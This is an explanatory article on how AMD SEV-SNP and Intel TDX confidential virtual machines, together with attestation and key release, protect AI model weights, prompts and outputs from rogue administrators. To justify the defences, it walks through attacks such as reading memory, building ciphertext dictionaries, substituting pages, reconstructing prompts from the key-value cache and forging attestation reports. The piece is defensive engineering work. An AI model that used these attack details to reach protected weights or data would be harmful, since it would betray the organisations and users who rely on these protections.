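# Confidential computing for AI inference: what AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX do against a rogue administrator

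## What could a rogue administrator take from an ordinary inference server?

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. AMD's server processors include one version, SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization–Secure Nested Paging), and Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). Each runs a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in memory closed to the rest of the physical machine, including the software administrators normally use to control it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview*, a 2021 slide deck, describes SEV-SNP as protection against a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), useful in public clouds and anywhere else users cannot trust the hosting environment.

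Cloud customers had the most obvious need for confidential computing. A customer who rents a server can encrypt its files and network traffic. But according to ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, the provider can still read the memory of the customer's virtual machines without restriction, and this has kept some organisations with sensitive data out of the cloud. The technique does not require a cloud, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body, applies the term equally to servers on an organisation's own premises.

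An organisation that runs a language model on its own hardware doesn't have to trust an outside provider, but some of its employees and contractors can read almost anything on its servers. In such an owner-operated facility, whether a data centre or a server room, the threat is the rogue administrator, meaning someone who misuses legitimate privileged access to servers or an attacker who has taken over a privileged account. Sometimes the model belongs to somebody else. NVIDIA publishes a reference design in which an AI developer delivers an encrypted proprietary model to a customer's own servers, so the developer has to worry about the customer's entire staff.

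Three things on an inference server (one that runs a trained model to answer requests) are worth protecting. The first is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model anywhere, without its owner's restrictions. The second is user data, which includes prompts, attached documents and answers. The third is the correctness of the output, meaning that the user receives what the approved model computed from the prompt as sent. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, concentrates on the secrecy of weights and user data. Correctness deserves equal attention when the attacker is an insider, because an administrator who can alter answers may do serious harm without stealing anything.

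An administrator who controls the host can also stop the service by switching the machine off or cutting its network. ANSSI, the Consortium and NVIDIA all place such attacks on availability outside what confidential computing prevents.

### The layers of a server

The host is the physical server together with its firmware, operating system and hypervisor. Firmware is the code that starts the machine before any operating system loads. The hypervisor creates virtual machines and shares the processor, memory and devices among them. The program that serves the model usually runs inside one of these virtual machines, under its own operating system, called the guest.

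The Confidential Computing Consortium explains that a breach at one layer can defeat the security of every layer above it. This gives a rogue administrator four kinds of access, which differ in how visible the administrator is to the software that handles the model.

An administrator with root access, the unrestricted account of an operating system, can open any file and inspect the memory of any program running under that system. Someone who controls the hypervisor doesn't need an account inside the virtual machine, because the hypervisor can read and write the virtual machine's memory from outside and alter its contents before it starts. Someone who controls the firmware, which sits below the hypervisor, can install an altered version that loads a tampered hypervisor to copy the memory. Someone with physical access can remove drives or attach equipment to the connections that carry data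 between the processor, memory and other components.

### The path of one request

In an example from the *Architecture Overview* for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up roughly 810 GB, or about 50 GB on each of sixteen NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Size alone does little to prevent theft, since a network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer all the weights in about eleven minutes.

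The weights begin as an encrypted file on a disk, so a technician who pulls the drive or an administrator who copies the file over the network gets only ciphertext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still count this as a loss, because a thief can keep the file until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher. Any of the four kinds of access also lets someone destroy the file. If the serving program does not check versions, an administrator could replace the file with an older encrypted copy of the model.

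To load the model, the server obtains a decryption key, commonly from a key management service, and places the decrypted weights in host memory, where encryption no longer protects them. A root user can read the credential the program uses to request the key, the key itself, and the weights. The hypervisor's administrator can copy the same memory from outside the virtual machine. Compromised firmware can also copy it, and an attacker with physical access can try to read the memory modules. In principle, all four can also write to memory and so change the model.

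An inference server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights and the input, because the matrix multiplications that produce a model's answer need their actual values. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, would avoid the problem, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

Next the weights move to the GPUs, the accelerator cards that do most of the arithmetic. vLLM runs one worker process per GPU, and each worker loads its own share. In an ordinary server, the weights cross the link between processor and card in plaintext (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their description is uncontroversial. A technician could tap the link. An administrator with root access has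 an easier method, because GPU debugging features, such as memory dumps, can expose what the card holds.

A user's prompt travels over an encrypted connection that ends at the server or at a gateway in front of it. vLLM's API server process splits the text into tokens (the word fragments that language models operate on) and passes them to an engine process, which schedules the work. From this point the prompt sits in memory as readable text and as token numbers that anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into text. A root user can read it there, or can switch on a log that records every prompt, which is easier and may look like routine maintenance. They can also insert instructions before the model processes the prompt. Someone who controls the hypervisor or firmware can do the same things with more effort, and physical access to memory exposes the same data.

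For every token, the model computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, and it uses those of all earlier tokens each time it produces a new one. The server stores them in a key-value cache to avoid repeating the calculation. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can reconstruct users' inputs from these numbers. One of the paper's techniques has little use against recent model designs, but a second works on the cache of any layer of the model. The attacker needs both the cache and the model's weights, and an administrator of an unprotected inference server can reach both.

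The cache can also leave the GPU, because it often runs to gigabytes and GPU memory is scarce. *Inside vLLM's New KV Offloading Connector* (Ozeri and Harnik) describes how vLLM 0.11.0 gained the ability to move cached data to the server's main memory. Further tiers have since been added, so the data can pass from host memory to storage and to other machines (vLLM, 2026). Offloading gives operators more speed and capacity, but it also gives more insiders access to the cache. A storage administrator who has never logged in to a GPU server may now hold data from which somebody with the model's weights could recover prompts.

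According to Luo and colleagues, production systems almost always handle the cache in plaintext for speed, and services that use confidential computing may deliberately keep it outside the protected area for the same reason. They propose scrambling the cache with a secret, reversible transformation, which mostly added less than 1% delay in their tests. A protected virtual machine does not secure data that its own software sends elsewhere unencrypted.

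Finally, the GPUs produce the answer token by token, and vLLM turns the tokens into text and streams it to the user. A root user can copy or rewrite the answer, send the request to a different model, or change the settings that control how the approved model chooses its words. Someone who controls the hypervisor or firmware can interfere by altering the program in memory. A physical attacker who can write to memory could in principle do the same, though finding the right bytes in a running system is much harder than editing a configuration file. The user would notice nothing in the connection itself, because network encryption can establish which server replied but not what software ran there.

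### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers divide data into three states: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use by a running program. Disk encryption protects data at rest against a stolen drive, and network encryption protects data in transit against someone who taps a cable. Both protections end by design when the data reaches the program that needs it, and an administrator of an ordinary server can access the data there, however strong the disk encryption is.

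Encryption in use keeps data encrypted until it reaches the processor. As ANSSI describes it, the processor reads data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to the workload, computes on it in isolation from other software, and encrypts it again before writing it back to memory. The key stays in the hardware, where the operating system and hypervisor can't access it.

### The basic terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of computation that the processor isolates from all other software on the machine, including the host's. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in the TEE, alter the data, or alter the code. These properties protect the correctness of the result as well as the secrecy of the data. The code is normally not secret because the host has to load it, so designers keep passwords and keys out of the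 initial image and supply them later.

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. Intel calls its version a trust domain. An earlier Intel technology, SGX, protected part of a single program, so developers had to divide their software into trusted and untrusted parts. SGX also did not support GPUs. A CVM runs existing applications without source code changes, which is much of its appeal for AI inference, where the software is large and changes every few weeks.

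The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary server, it includes the entire host and, in effect, the people who run it. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) removes the host's start-up firmware, operating system and hypervisor from the TCB. The TCB still includes the processor and its vendor-signed firmware, plus everything inside the CVM: the guest operating system, its libraries and the serving program. For inference, it must also include the GPU. This TCB is smaller but still large, and a flaw in the serving program can expose the weights.

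A launch measurement is a cryptographic hash of what was loaded into a CVM when it started, so changing one byte of the measured image changes the hash. The measurement covers only the launch, so it stays the same if an intruder exploits a bug an hour later.

Attestation is a signed report from the hardware that lets a remote party check which software runs in a TEE and on what kind of chip. The report contains the launch measurement and details of the processor and its firmware, and the recipient can trace the signature back to the chip maker. The natural recipient is a key release service, which releases the decryption key for the weights only to a machine whose attestation meets a set policy. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a CVM that nobody attests does not meet the definition of confidential computing, because without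 attestation other systems cannot withhold data from a machine that lacks the protection.

### Four attackers and five kinds of insider

ANSSI distinguishes four attackers whom a user of this technology might face:

- another tenant, who runs a separate virtual machine on the same server and may pick up information through flaws in the isolation between them;
- a malicious administrator of the host, such as a rogue employee or partner, who can change workloads before they start and read or write their memory as they run;
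- a physical attacker, who can read and write the contents of memory and tamper with the connections between components, and who in the most sophisticated cases extracts secrets from the TEE itself;
- the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, who can obtain the private keys built into the hardware on which every attestation depends.

In an owner-operated facility, the other tenant may just be another department, but it is still a potential attacker because a tenant who breaks out of a virtual machine can gain an administrator's powers. Vendors built confidential computing to protect against a malicious administrator. ANSSI calls protection from an untrusted hypervisor the technology's core value, but does not consider it secure enough against an administrator who mounts targeted attacks. Every version of the scheme requires trusting the manufacturer.

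The sources disagree about physical attacks. The Consortium's 2022 paper puts basic physical attacks in scope, including reading data from chilled memory chips and monitoring the connections between components, but excludes long or invasive work on the processor itself. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. In its bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to release a fix for an attack that required access to the motherboard, saying the attack was outside its published threat model. The vendor's position matters most to a buyer because it determines which flaws the vendor will repair.

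In its categories, ANSSI assumes that the administrator and the physical attacker are different people. At the organisation's own site, they may be colleagues or the same person. "Administrator" also covers several jobs with different powers. The table separates these jobs, starting from the division of responsibilities in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*. NVIDIA treats the staff who run the physical platform as one party, but a real site usually has at least three groups of them.

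| Role | What the person controls | What the person could reach on an ordinary server | Does a CVM aim to stop this person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and hypervisor staff | Host operating system, hypervisor, storage, network | Weights, prompts, cache and answers in memory; files and settings | Yes |
| Firmware staff | Start-up code and its updates | The same, through altered software beneath the operating system | Yes for the host's firmware; the processor's own firmware stays in the TCB |
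| Technicians with rack access | Drives, memory modules, cards, cables | Encrypted drives; plaintext in memory and on internal links | Only in part |
| Key holders | Decryption keys and the policy for their release | The weights, given a copy of the encrypted file | No |
| Image builders | The software that runs inside the virtual machine | Everything that software handles | No |

The last two rows deserve more attention than they usually get. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator or a malicious guest image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the first attack could happen. An intruder takes over the administrator account of a company that keeps its model in a cloud, finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, and edits the key's access policy to give himself access. Hardware that guards an inference server's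 memory does not stop him, because he never touches that memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are equally worried about the machines on which developers build the image, because malicious code added there runs inside the protected area, next to the decrypted weights.

The table has no row for engineers who log in to the virtual machine itself to fix problems. A CVM shuts out the host, but a root user inside the guest can read as much as before. The Confidential Computing Consortium therefore claims a much smaller threat from an organisation's own insiders, including system administrators and site reliability engineers, only for deployments that remove interactive logins altogether and attest the application as well as the machine. It concedes that removing logins and restricting logging leaves operations staff with fewer ways to investigate and fix faults.

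## How do SEV-SNP and TDX keep the host out of a virtual machine?

Under SEV-SNP and TDX, the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines run, for how long and in which parts of memory, because operators need that control to run a data centre. But it cannot read the memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM), or change that memory undetected. Both designs encrypt the memory. AMD adds a table of page owners that the processor checks, while Intel adds its own software between the hypervisor and the virtual machines.

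### SEV-SNP

AMD built its protection in three stages, and only the last covers a rogue administrator. SEV, from 2016, encrypted a virtual machine's memory. SEV-ES, from 2017, extended the encryption to the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on. In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) says both earlier versions assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning one with bugs but no bad intent. SEV-SNP assumes that the hypervisor is malicious and may be working with the BIOS (the host's start-up firmware), device drivers and other virtual machines. AMD's product page for SEV lists SEV-SNP for EPYC 7003 server processors and later generations.

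Every guest has its own encryption keys, which a random number generator on the chip creates when the guest starts (AMD, 2022). The keys go into the memory controllers, the circuits that carry all traffic between the processor and the memory modules. The number of keys limits how many CVMs one server can run. The first EPYC generation had 15, and the 8004 and 9004 series have 1,006, far more than an inference server with a few large virtual machines needs.

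The Platform Security Processor (PSP), which AMD now calls the AMD Secure Processor, manages the keys and the guest's lifecycle. At launch, the hypervisor asks the PSP to install the first pages of the guest's software. (A page is a block of memory, usually 4,096 bytes.) The PSP hashes the pages' contents and addresses to produce the launch measurement. When the hypervisor moves a page to disk to free up memory, the PSP attaches an authentication tag to it and, before the page returns, checks that its contents and address haven't changed.

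The guest chooses which of its pages are private by setting one bit in its own page tables. Most pages are private, and the rest are shared with the host because network and disk traffic has to pass through memory the host can read. AMD's guarantees cover only the private pages, so the guest's software has to encrypt anything sensitive before putting it in a shared page.

Encryption hides data but does not stop anyone from overwriting it. An administrator without the key could still fill a page with junk, or save a page's ciphertext and restore it later, when it would decrypt to out-of-date contents. SEV-SNP blocks such writes with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which has one entry for each page of memory that virtual machines may use. The entry records whether the hypervisor, the PSP or a particular guest owns the page, and only the owner can write to that page.

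The check takes place during address translation. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor converts into physical ones by looking them up in page tables. Inside a virtual machine there are two conversions:

1. The guest's own page tables turn the program's address into a guest physical address, which is where the guest operating system believes the data is.
2. The hypervisor's page tables, called nested page tables, turn the guest physical address into a system physical address, which is where the data really is.

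The processor then looks up the RMP entry for the system physical address. For a private page, the entry must name this guest and contain the guest physical address that the processor has just translated. If either is wrong, the processor raises an exception and refuses the access. It makes a similar check when a device such as a network card accesses memory directly, so an administrator can't use a device to get around the table. Software can't write to the RMP directly, so the hypervisor has to use an instruction called RMPUPDATE to assign a page to a guest or take it back.

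These checks take time, and they also slow down memory writes by the hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines. AMD (2026) has published a feature called RMPOPT to reduce this delay. The hypervisor's reads don't need a check, because AMD relies on encryption to make the data useless to the hypervisor.

The RMP ensures that each physical page belongs to only one guest address, but the hypervisor controls the nested page tables and could still map one guest address to different physical pages at different times. AMD addresses this with page validation. A page newly assigned to a guest is unusable until the guest runs the PVALIDATE instruction, which sets a "validated" bit in the page's RMP entry. Only the guest can do this, and it must never validate the same address twice. The simplest way to follow that rule is to validate all memory at start-up and none afterwards. The protection therefore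 depends partly on the guest operating system, and a kernel that validates carelessly loses the guarantee even if the hardware works correctly.

Registers need their own protection because the processor saves them in memory every time it switches from the guest to the hypervisor. SEV-SNP encrypts them before saving them. An optional setting also scrambles the values differently at each switch, so that the same values don't produce the same ciphertext every time.

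Several other features deal with false information from the hypervisor. A guest normally relies on the hypervisor to report what the processor can do. If the hypervisor understates how much space is needed to save processor state, the guest may reserve too little memory and overwrite the data stored after it. The PSP can check the reported values. The hypervisor also delivers interrupts, the signals that make an operating system pause its current work to handle an event, and a malicious hypervisor could send them when the guest assumes they can't occur. SEV-SNP has optional modes that restrict how the hypervisor can deliver interrupts.

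A guest can also divide itself into four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with separate permissions for each page of memory. A small security program at level 0 might handle interrupts and stop the main operating system at level 3 from running code in certain pages. If the serving program and its operating system run at the same level, the levels don't protect the weights from a root user inside the guest.

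Nothing checks the hypervisor's reads, so an administrator can repeatedly copy a guest's encrypted memory and watch it change, which can reveal information even without the key. AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek* offers ciphertext hiding as the remedy on Zen 5 processors. When this feature is on, host software that tries to read a private page gets the constant value 0xff. AMD added the feature to its *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) in a September 2023 revision. Kalra's 2025 patch added support for it to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and the patch is now part of the kernel.

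The patch leaves ciphertext hiding off by default, and the host's administrator has to turn it on. A rogue administrator would leave it off, so an organisation that wants the protection needs someone other than the administrator to confirm the setting before the machine receives any weights.

### TDX

TDX relies more on software than SEV-SNP does. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, manages the trust domains (Intel's name for CVMs) on a server. It runs from a reserved area of memory in a special processor mode called Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), and the processor measures it. Intel's overview of TDX describes the module as a peer of the hypervisor. The hypervisor still allocates the machine's resources, but it has to go through the module to run a trust domain or give it memory.

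Each trust domain has its own encryption key in the hardware. The processor selects a key using a KeyID, a number in the top bits of the physical address. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) gives the example of a processor with 52-bit addresses that uses the top four bits for KeyIDs and sets aside three of them for TDX. Outside SEAM, software can't use those three bits because the processor treats them as reserved. The hypervisor therefore can't write an address that would make the memory controller decrypt data with a trust domain's key.

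TDX also keeps an ownership bit for every cache line, the 64-byte unit that the processor moves between memory and its caches. The hardware sets the bit to 1 when it writes the line with a trust domain's private key and to 0 when it uses any other key. On later reads, the hardware compares the bit with the kind of key in use.

The two designs differ most in address translation. AMD lets the hypervisor keep the nested page tables and checks the results, whereas Intel takes the tables for private memory away from the hypervisor. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that TDX keeps these secure page tables in memory, encrypted with the trust domain's own key, and that only the TDX module manages them. When a table needs more room, the hypervisor supplies an empty page and the module fills in the initial entries.

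The ownership bit alone provides what Intel calls logical integrity, which is the default mode according to De Meulemeester and colleagues. It shows that the right kind of key wrote a line, but not that the contents are intact. The alternative, cryptographic integrity, adds a message authentication code to every line. The processor calculates this short value from the data with a secret key and recalculates it when it reads the line back. If the two values differ, the data has changed since it was written.

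Intel's paper gives the length of the code as 28 bits in one place and 29 in another. At 28 bits, a random change would have about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. The calculation uses the encrypted data, the ownership bit, a separate secret key, and a value derived from the data's address and the trust domain's key, so a line copied from another address or another trust domain also fails.

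Cryptographic integrity protects better against Rowhammer, an attack in which software reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Logical integrity detects such a change only if it hits the ownership bit. Cryptographic integrity reduces reliability, however, because the processor stores the integrity codes in memory space otherwise used for error correction. Intel's statement on interposer attacks lists cryptographic integrity for 5th-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 models with performance cores. A site that buys TDX hardware has to check that the processor supports this mode and that it is turned on.

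### Three attempts on one page of weights

Suppose a CVM has loaded a model into its private memory, and an administrator with full control of the hypervisor picks out one 4 KiB page. At two bytes per weight, the page holds 2,048 weights.

The administrator first tries to read the page. On an AMD server without ciphertext hiding, the read returns 4,096 bytes of ciphertext. With ciphertext hiding, it returns a repeated constant value. On an Intel server, the hardware detects that the page is marked private but the read uses a shared key, and it returns a fixed pattern that depends on the processor model. In cryptographic mode, it may also mark the result as poisoned, a hardware warning that the data is invalid. The administrator gets no weights in any of these cases, but an AMD server without ciphertext hiding does give them ciphertext to study.

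Next the administrator tries to overwrite the page. The RMP entry shows that the page belongs to the guest, so AMD's processor blocks the write and raises a page fault in the hypervisor, and the weights don't change. The administrator could use RMPUPDATE to take the page back and write to it. But when the hypervisor assigns the page to the guest again, the processor clears the validated bit, and the guest gets an exception the next time it uses that address.

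Intel's processor doesn't block a hypervisor's write to a trust domain's memory, because the hardware doesn't check the ownership bit when software overwrites a full cache line. The administrator's write sets that bit to 0, which no longer matches the trust domain's private key. When the trust domain next reads the line, the processor returns a fixed pattern marked as poisoned. If the administrator changes only part of a line, the processor sets the rest to zero. The original weights are lost, but the model never computes with the administrator's numbers.

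An attacker on an Intel host can destroy the contents of a running model. The effects may spread beyond that model, because the processor shuts down SEAM if the TDX module itself reads a poisoned line. Intel treats this as a loss of availability, which it doesn't promise to prevent.

The third attempt is to put a different page in place of the original. On the AMD server it would go like this:

1. The guest has already validated address A, which leads to physical page X, where the weights are.
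2. The administrator prepares another physical page, Y, and uses RMPUPDATE to assign it to the guest at address A. The processor sets the validated bit for Y to 0.
3. The administrator edits the nested page tables so that A leads to Y.
4. The guest reads from A. The processor finds that Y has not been validated and sends the guest an exception.

Both of the administrator's changes appear to work. But the guest's operating system validated address A long ago, so this exception should never occur for that address. The guest can therefore treat it as a sign of an attack and shut down. If the administrator skips step 2 and redirects A to a page the guest already uses elsewhere, the guest address in the RMP entry doesn't match and the processor blocks the access.

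On the Intel server, the administrator can't edit the secure page tables because they are private memory too. Overwriting them blindly would clear their ownership bits, and the hardware would detect the change the next time it used them. Preparing a substitute page in advance would also fail, because the hypervisor can only write it with a shared key, and a trust domain that read it as private memory would get poisoned data.

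### Why the same data always encrypts the same way

Both vendors encrypt memory with AES, a standard cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. Current processors use it in a mode called AES-XTS, and earlier EPYC generations used the closely related XEX. In simplified form, the calculation is:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the original block, C is the encrypted block, E is AES encryption with the guest's key, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. T, the tweak, comes from the block's physical address. AMD processors also mix in a random value generated each time the server starts.

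The tweak makes the same block of memory encrypt differently at each address. Without it, identical blocks, such as those in long runs of zeros, would all produce the same ciphertext and reveal the layout of the data. But while a guest runs, its key and the tweak for each address stay the same, so a given value at a given address always produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

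Somebody who can observe the ciphertext repeatedly can use this to learn about the guest's data. If they know that the guest has written a zero to some address, they can record the ciphertext and recognise a zero there later. If the guest writes to an address and the ciphertext stays the same, they know the value didn't change. Intel points out that each 64-byte cache line consists of four blocks, and an observer can build a dictionary for each one.

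How much this reveals depends on the data. AMD gives the example of an eight-byte secret that straddles two blocks, with only its first byte in the first block. If the other 15 bytes of that block never change, the block has only 256 possible ciphertexts, and the observer can work out the byte. If the secret were aligned so that all eight bytes fell in one block, there would be 2⁶⁴ possibilities.

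Model weights are a poor target for this technique because the program usually writes them once and each block contains eight of them. Small values that change often are easier to work out. A token number from a user's prompt has perhaps a hundred thousand possible values, and if the other bytes in its block stay constant, an observer with a dictionary could identify the token.

Cryptographic keys can also leak. AMD describes a common signing algorithm that either swaps two numbers or leaves them alone, depending on each bit of a secret key. Even if the program takes the same time in both cases, it can reveal the key to anyone who can see whether the ciphertext changed. AMD recommends that developers pad sensitive values with random data or a counter, combine them with a random mask before storing them, or write them to a new address each time. Developers of cryptographic libraries can do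 this for a few critical routines, but nobody is likely to do it for an entire inference system, with its operating system, drivers and serving software.

Ciphertext hiding and Intel's fixed pattern keep host software from seeing the ciphertext. They don't stop someone from reading it off the electrical connection between the processor and the memory, because they leave the encryption itself unchanged. Intel therefore claims confidentiality against a physical attacker only if the attacker sees each piece of ciphertext no more than once, for example by removing the memory modules and reading them after the machine has stopped.

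### Why neither design guarantees freshness

Freshness means that a read from memory returns the latest data written there. AMD promises that, even in the presence of malicious software, a guest that writes a value to a private address will later read back that value or get an exception. Intel likewise claims protection against replay, the reuse of old data, by attackers who have only software. Both promises depend on access controls that keep other software from writing to the guest's memory.

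Memory encryption does not prevent an attacker from restoring old data, because the ciphertext carries no record of when the guest wrote it. If someone bypasses the access controls by interfering with the memory hardware and puts an old copy back at the same address, it decrypts correctly and the guest carries on with the old contents. Model weights rarely change, but an attacker could restore what a page may have held before the model loaded, or old versions of page tables and security settings, which change during normal operation.

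Cryptographic integrity does not prevent replay. Its authentication code does not depend on a version number or time, so an old cache line restored with its old authentication code passes the check. According to Intel's memory paper and its white paper on TDX, neither mode protects against physical replay.

The designers could have included freshness, but it is hard to provide for a large memory. The processor would need a version number for every cache line and would have to change it at each write. One terabyte of memory has about 17 billion cache lines, far too many for the chip to track internally. The version numbers would have to go into ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore old copies of them too. The usual solution is a tree in which each level of version numbers protects the level below and the top level stays inside the processor.

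At eight bytes each, the version numbers for the bottom level alone would take up an eighth as much space as the memory they protect. If each block in the tree covered eight blocks below it, a one-terabyte system would need a tree about a dozen levels high. A single read could then require several more reads to check the version numbers, though caching would avoid many of them. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the vendors left freshness out so that their memory encryption could handle large cloud workloads. Inference would be among the worst affected workloads, since it fills hundreds of gigabytes and reads much of that data repeatedly.

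Deterministic encryption is a compromise of the same kind. To produce different ciphertext at each write, the processor would need a new random value or counter each time and space to store it. AES-XTS needs no extra space because the encrypted data is as long as the original. For cryptographic integrity, Intel placed the authentication codes in the error-correction space so that they would take no memory from programs and add no memory traffic.

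### What AMD and Intel promise

Both vendors say which attacks their designs should stop, and the table below sets out their positions.

| Threat | AMD's position on SEV-SNP | Intel's position on TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor reads or alters private memory | In scope | In scope |
| Untrusted host firmware | In scope: AMD assumes that the BIOS is malicious, but trusts its own firmware on the chip | In scope as part of the untrusted host, but platform firmware must check and lock the memory configuration before TDX starts |
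| Side channels | Mostly out of scope, with optional protection against some attacks on branch prediction | Largely left to the guest's software |
| Physical attacks | Reading memory modules after removal is in scope; tampering with memory while the guest runs is out of scope | Partial protection against reading; partial protection against tampering in cryptographic mode and none in logical mode; no protection against replay |
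| Denial of service by the host | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Denial of service by the guest against the host | In scope | In scope |

AMD names the BIOS as untrusted. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* states Intel's aim more generally, as removing the guest's need to trust the host and its hypervisor. But according to Intel's memory paper, TDX can't start until platform firmware has checked that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which would let an attacker reach a protected location through an unprotected address. The firmware must also lock the settings so that nobody can change the arrangement later. An administrator's ability to interfere with firmware therefore still matters, even though the BIOS cannot directly access a trust domain's memory.

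Side channels are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing, its power use or the parts of memory it touches. AMD does not try to stop a hypervisor from following which pages a guest uses or how the guest affects shared caches. It argues that such monitoring typically reveals which program is running, and that the data is usually more sensitive. This argument is weaker for software whose memory accesses depend on secret values, which AMD tells developers to avoid writing. Zen 5 processors also restrict what the host can learn from performance counters, and AMD's bulletin on power side channels points to a setting that limits the hypervisor's access to power readings.

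One of Intel's protections makes a side channel worse. To stop the hypervisor from exploiting two addresses that refer to the same memory under different keys, the hardware allows only one of them in the cache at a time. Intel acknowledges that an attacker can use this behaviour to learn when a guest uses a single cache line, though not what the line contains.

In its *TDXRay* bulletin, AMD classified the techniques in research on page-level and cache-line tracking as known and out of scope, and recommended careful programming. Intel decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for two attacks that used hardware attached to the memory connection. It reasoned that AES-XTS gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against such an attacker.

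AMD's position on physical attacks may be changing. In 2020 it excluded tampering with running memory because such attacks were very complex and required considerable resources and local access. Its product page now lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the new capabilities of the EPYC 9006 generation, but doesn't specify which attacks. Intel tells those who rely on its processors to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. In an owner-operated facility, the owner is responsible for that protection.

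## How does attestation decide which machine receives the weights?

SEV-SNP and TDX protect a model only if the administrator runs it in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) started from the right image with the right settings. A rogue administrator might not do this, so the key release service, which runs on another system, withholds the key that decrypts the weights until the CVM has passed attestation.

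### One start-up, from image to weights

The build team first assembles the CVM image, which contains the guest's start-up firmware, an operating system kernel, the serving program and a small program that requests the weight key. From these files the team calculates the launch measurement that a correct start will produce, a 48-byte hash, and records it in the release policy. On AMD processors the hash also covers the starting registers of every virtual processor, so the expected value differs between a machine with 64 virtual processors and one with 32.

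The hypervisor then loads the image into memory and launches it. The administrator decides where and when this happens, and can substitute any file or setting. But the PSP on an AMD server, or the TDX module on an Intel server, calculates the measurement, and the hypervisor cannot supply a different hash.

Once the guest is running, it generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory. The release service sends it a nonce, a random number for one use only. The guest combines the nonce with its public key and asks the hardware for an attestation report that includes the result. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, give the calculation for Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform they develop:

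D = SHA3-512(public key ∥ nonce)

Here ∥ joins two byte strings. D is 64 bytes long, exactly filling the field that both vendors reserve for the guest's own data. The public key ties the report to this CVM, and the nonce stops an administrator from reusing an old report.

A verifier, which may be part of the release service or a separate program, now makes five checks:

1. The signature leads back to AMD's or Intel's root certificate.
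2. The firmware is no older than the policy allows.
3. The debug flag is off.
4. The launch measurement matches the recorded value.
5. D matches the value the verifier calculates from the public key and the nonce.

If all five checks succeed, the release service encrypts the weight key with the CVM's public key and sends it to the CVM. The administrator can copy the message as it crosses the host's network but can't decrypt it. The CVM recovers the weight key, reads the encrypted weights from disk and decrypts them in its private memory. A GPU needs a separate attestation before it receives the weights.

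The key can also be kept outside the release service. ANSSI describes how the hardware can bind it to one machine, but then the workload can't move to another server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a key management service can enforce the rule itself by decrypting only for requests from an attested TEE. ANSSI found in 2025 that the field lacked mature software for connecting attestation to the delivery of secrets.

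### The two certificate chains

The verifier must confirm that a real AMD or Intel processor signed the report. It follows a chain of certificates, each signed with the key above it, from the report's signature up to a root certificate that the chip maker publishes.

On an AMD server, the PSP signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which is unique to that chip. AMD's intermediate signing key, the ASK, certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key, the ARK, certifies the ASK. Verifiers can download the certificates from AMD's Key Distribution Service.

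Intel's attestation chain is longer than AMD's, as *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes. The trust domain gets an unsigned report from the TDX module and passes it to the quoting enclave, a small program that runs on the host under the older SGX technology. The quoting enclave signs the report with an attestation key, producing what Intel calls a quote. The processor's Provisioning Certification Key certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the processor's key through an online service.

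The unsigned report passes through the host to reach the quoting enclave. It carries an authentication code that the enclave can check on the same processor, so an administrator who alters the report only makes it useless. The quoting enclave depends on SGX, however, so a break in SGX on that machine also undermines TDX attestation. On either vendor's hardware, someone who obtains a signing key can forge reports. Researchers have forged reports both through software and with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its slot.

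Neither certificate chain shows who owns the chip. An administrator could take the encrypted weights and the approved image to a genuine AMD server at home, where nobody would stop them from attaching equipment to the memory. That server's report would pass all five checks. An organisation can defend against this by listing the identifiers of its own chips in the policy, and Cocos AI's policy file has a field for them. The owner can record the identifiers when the servers arrive, but outside clients have a harder time finding them out. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a more general version, in which an organisation endorses its machines so that a client can check whom a machine belongs to.

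### Swapped images and debugging

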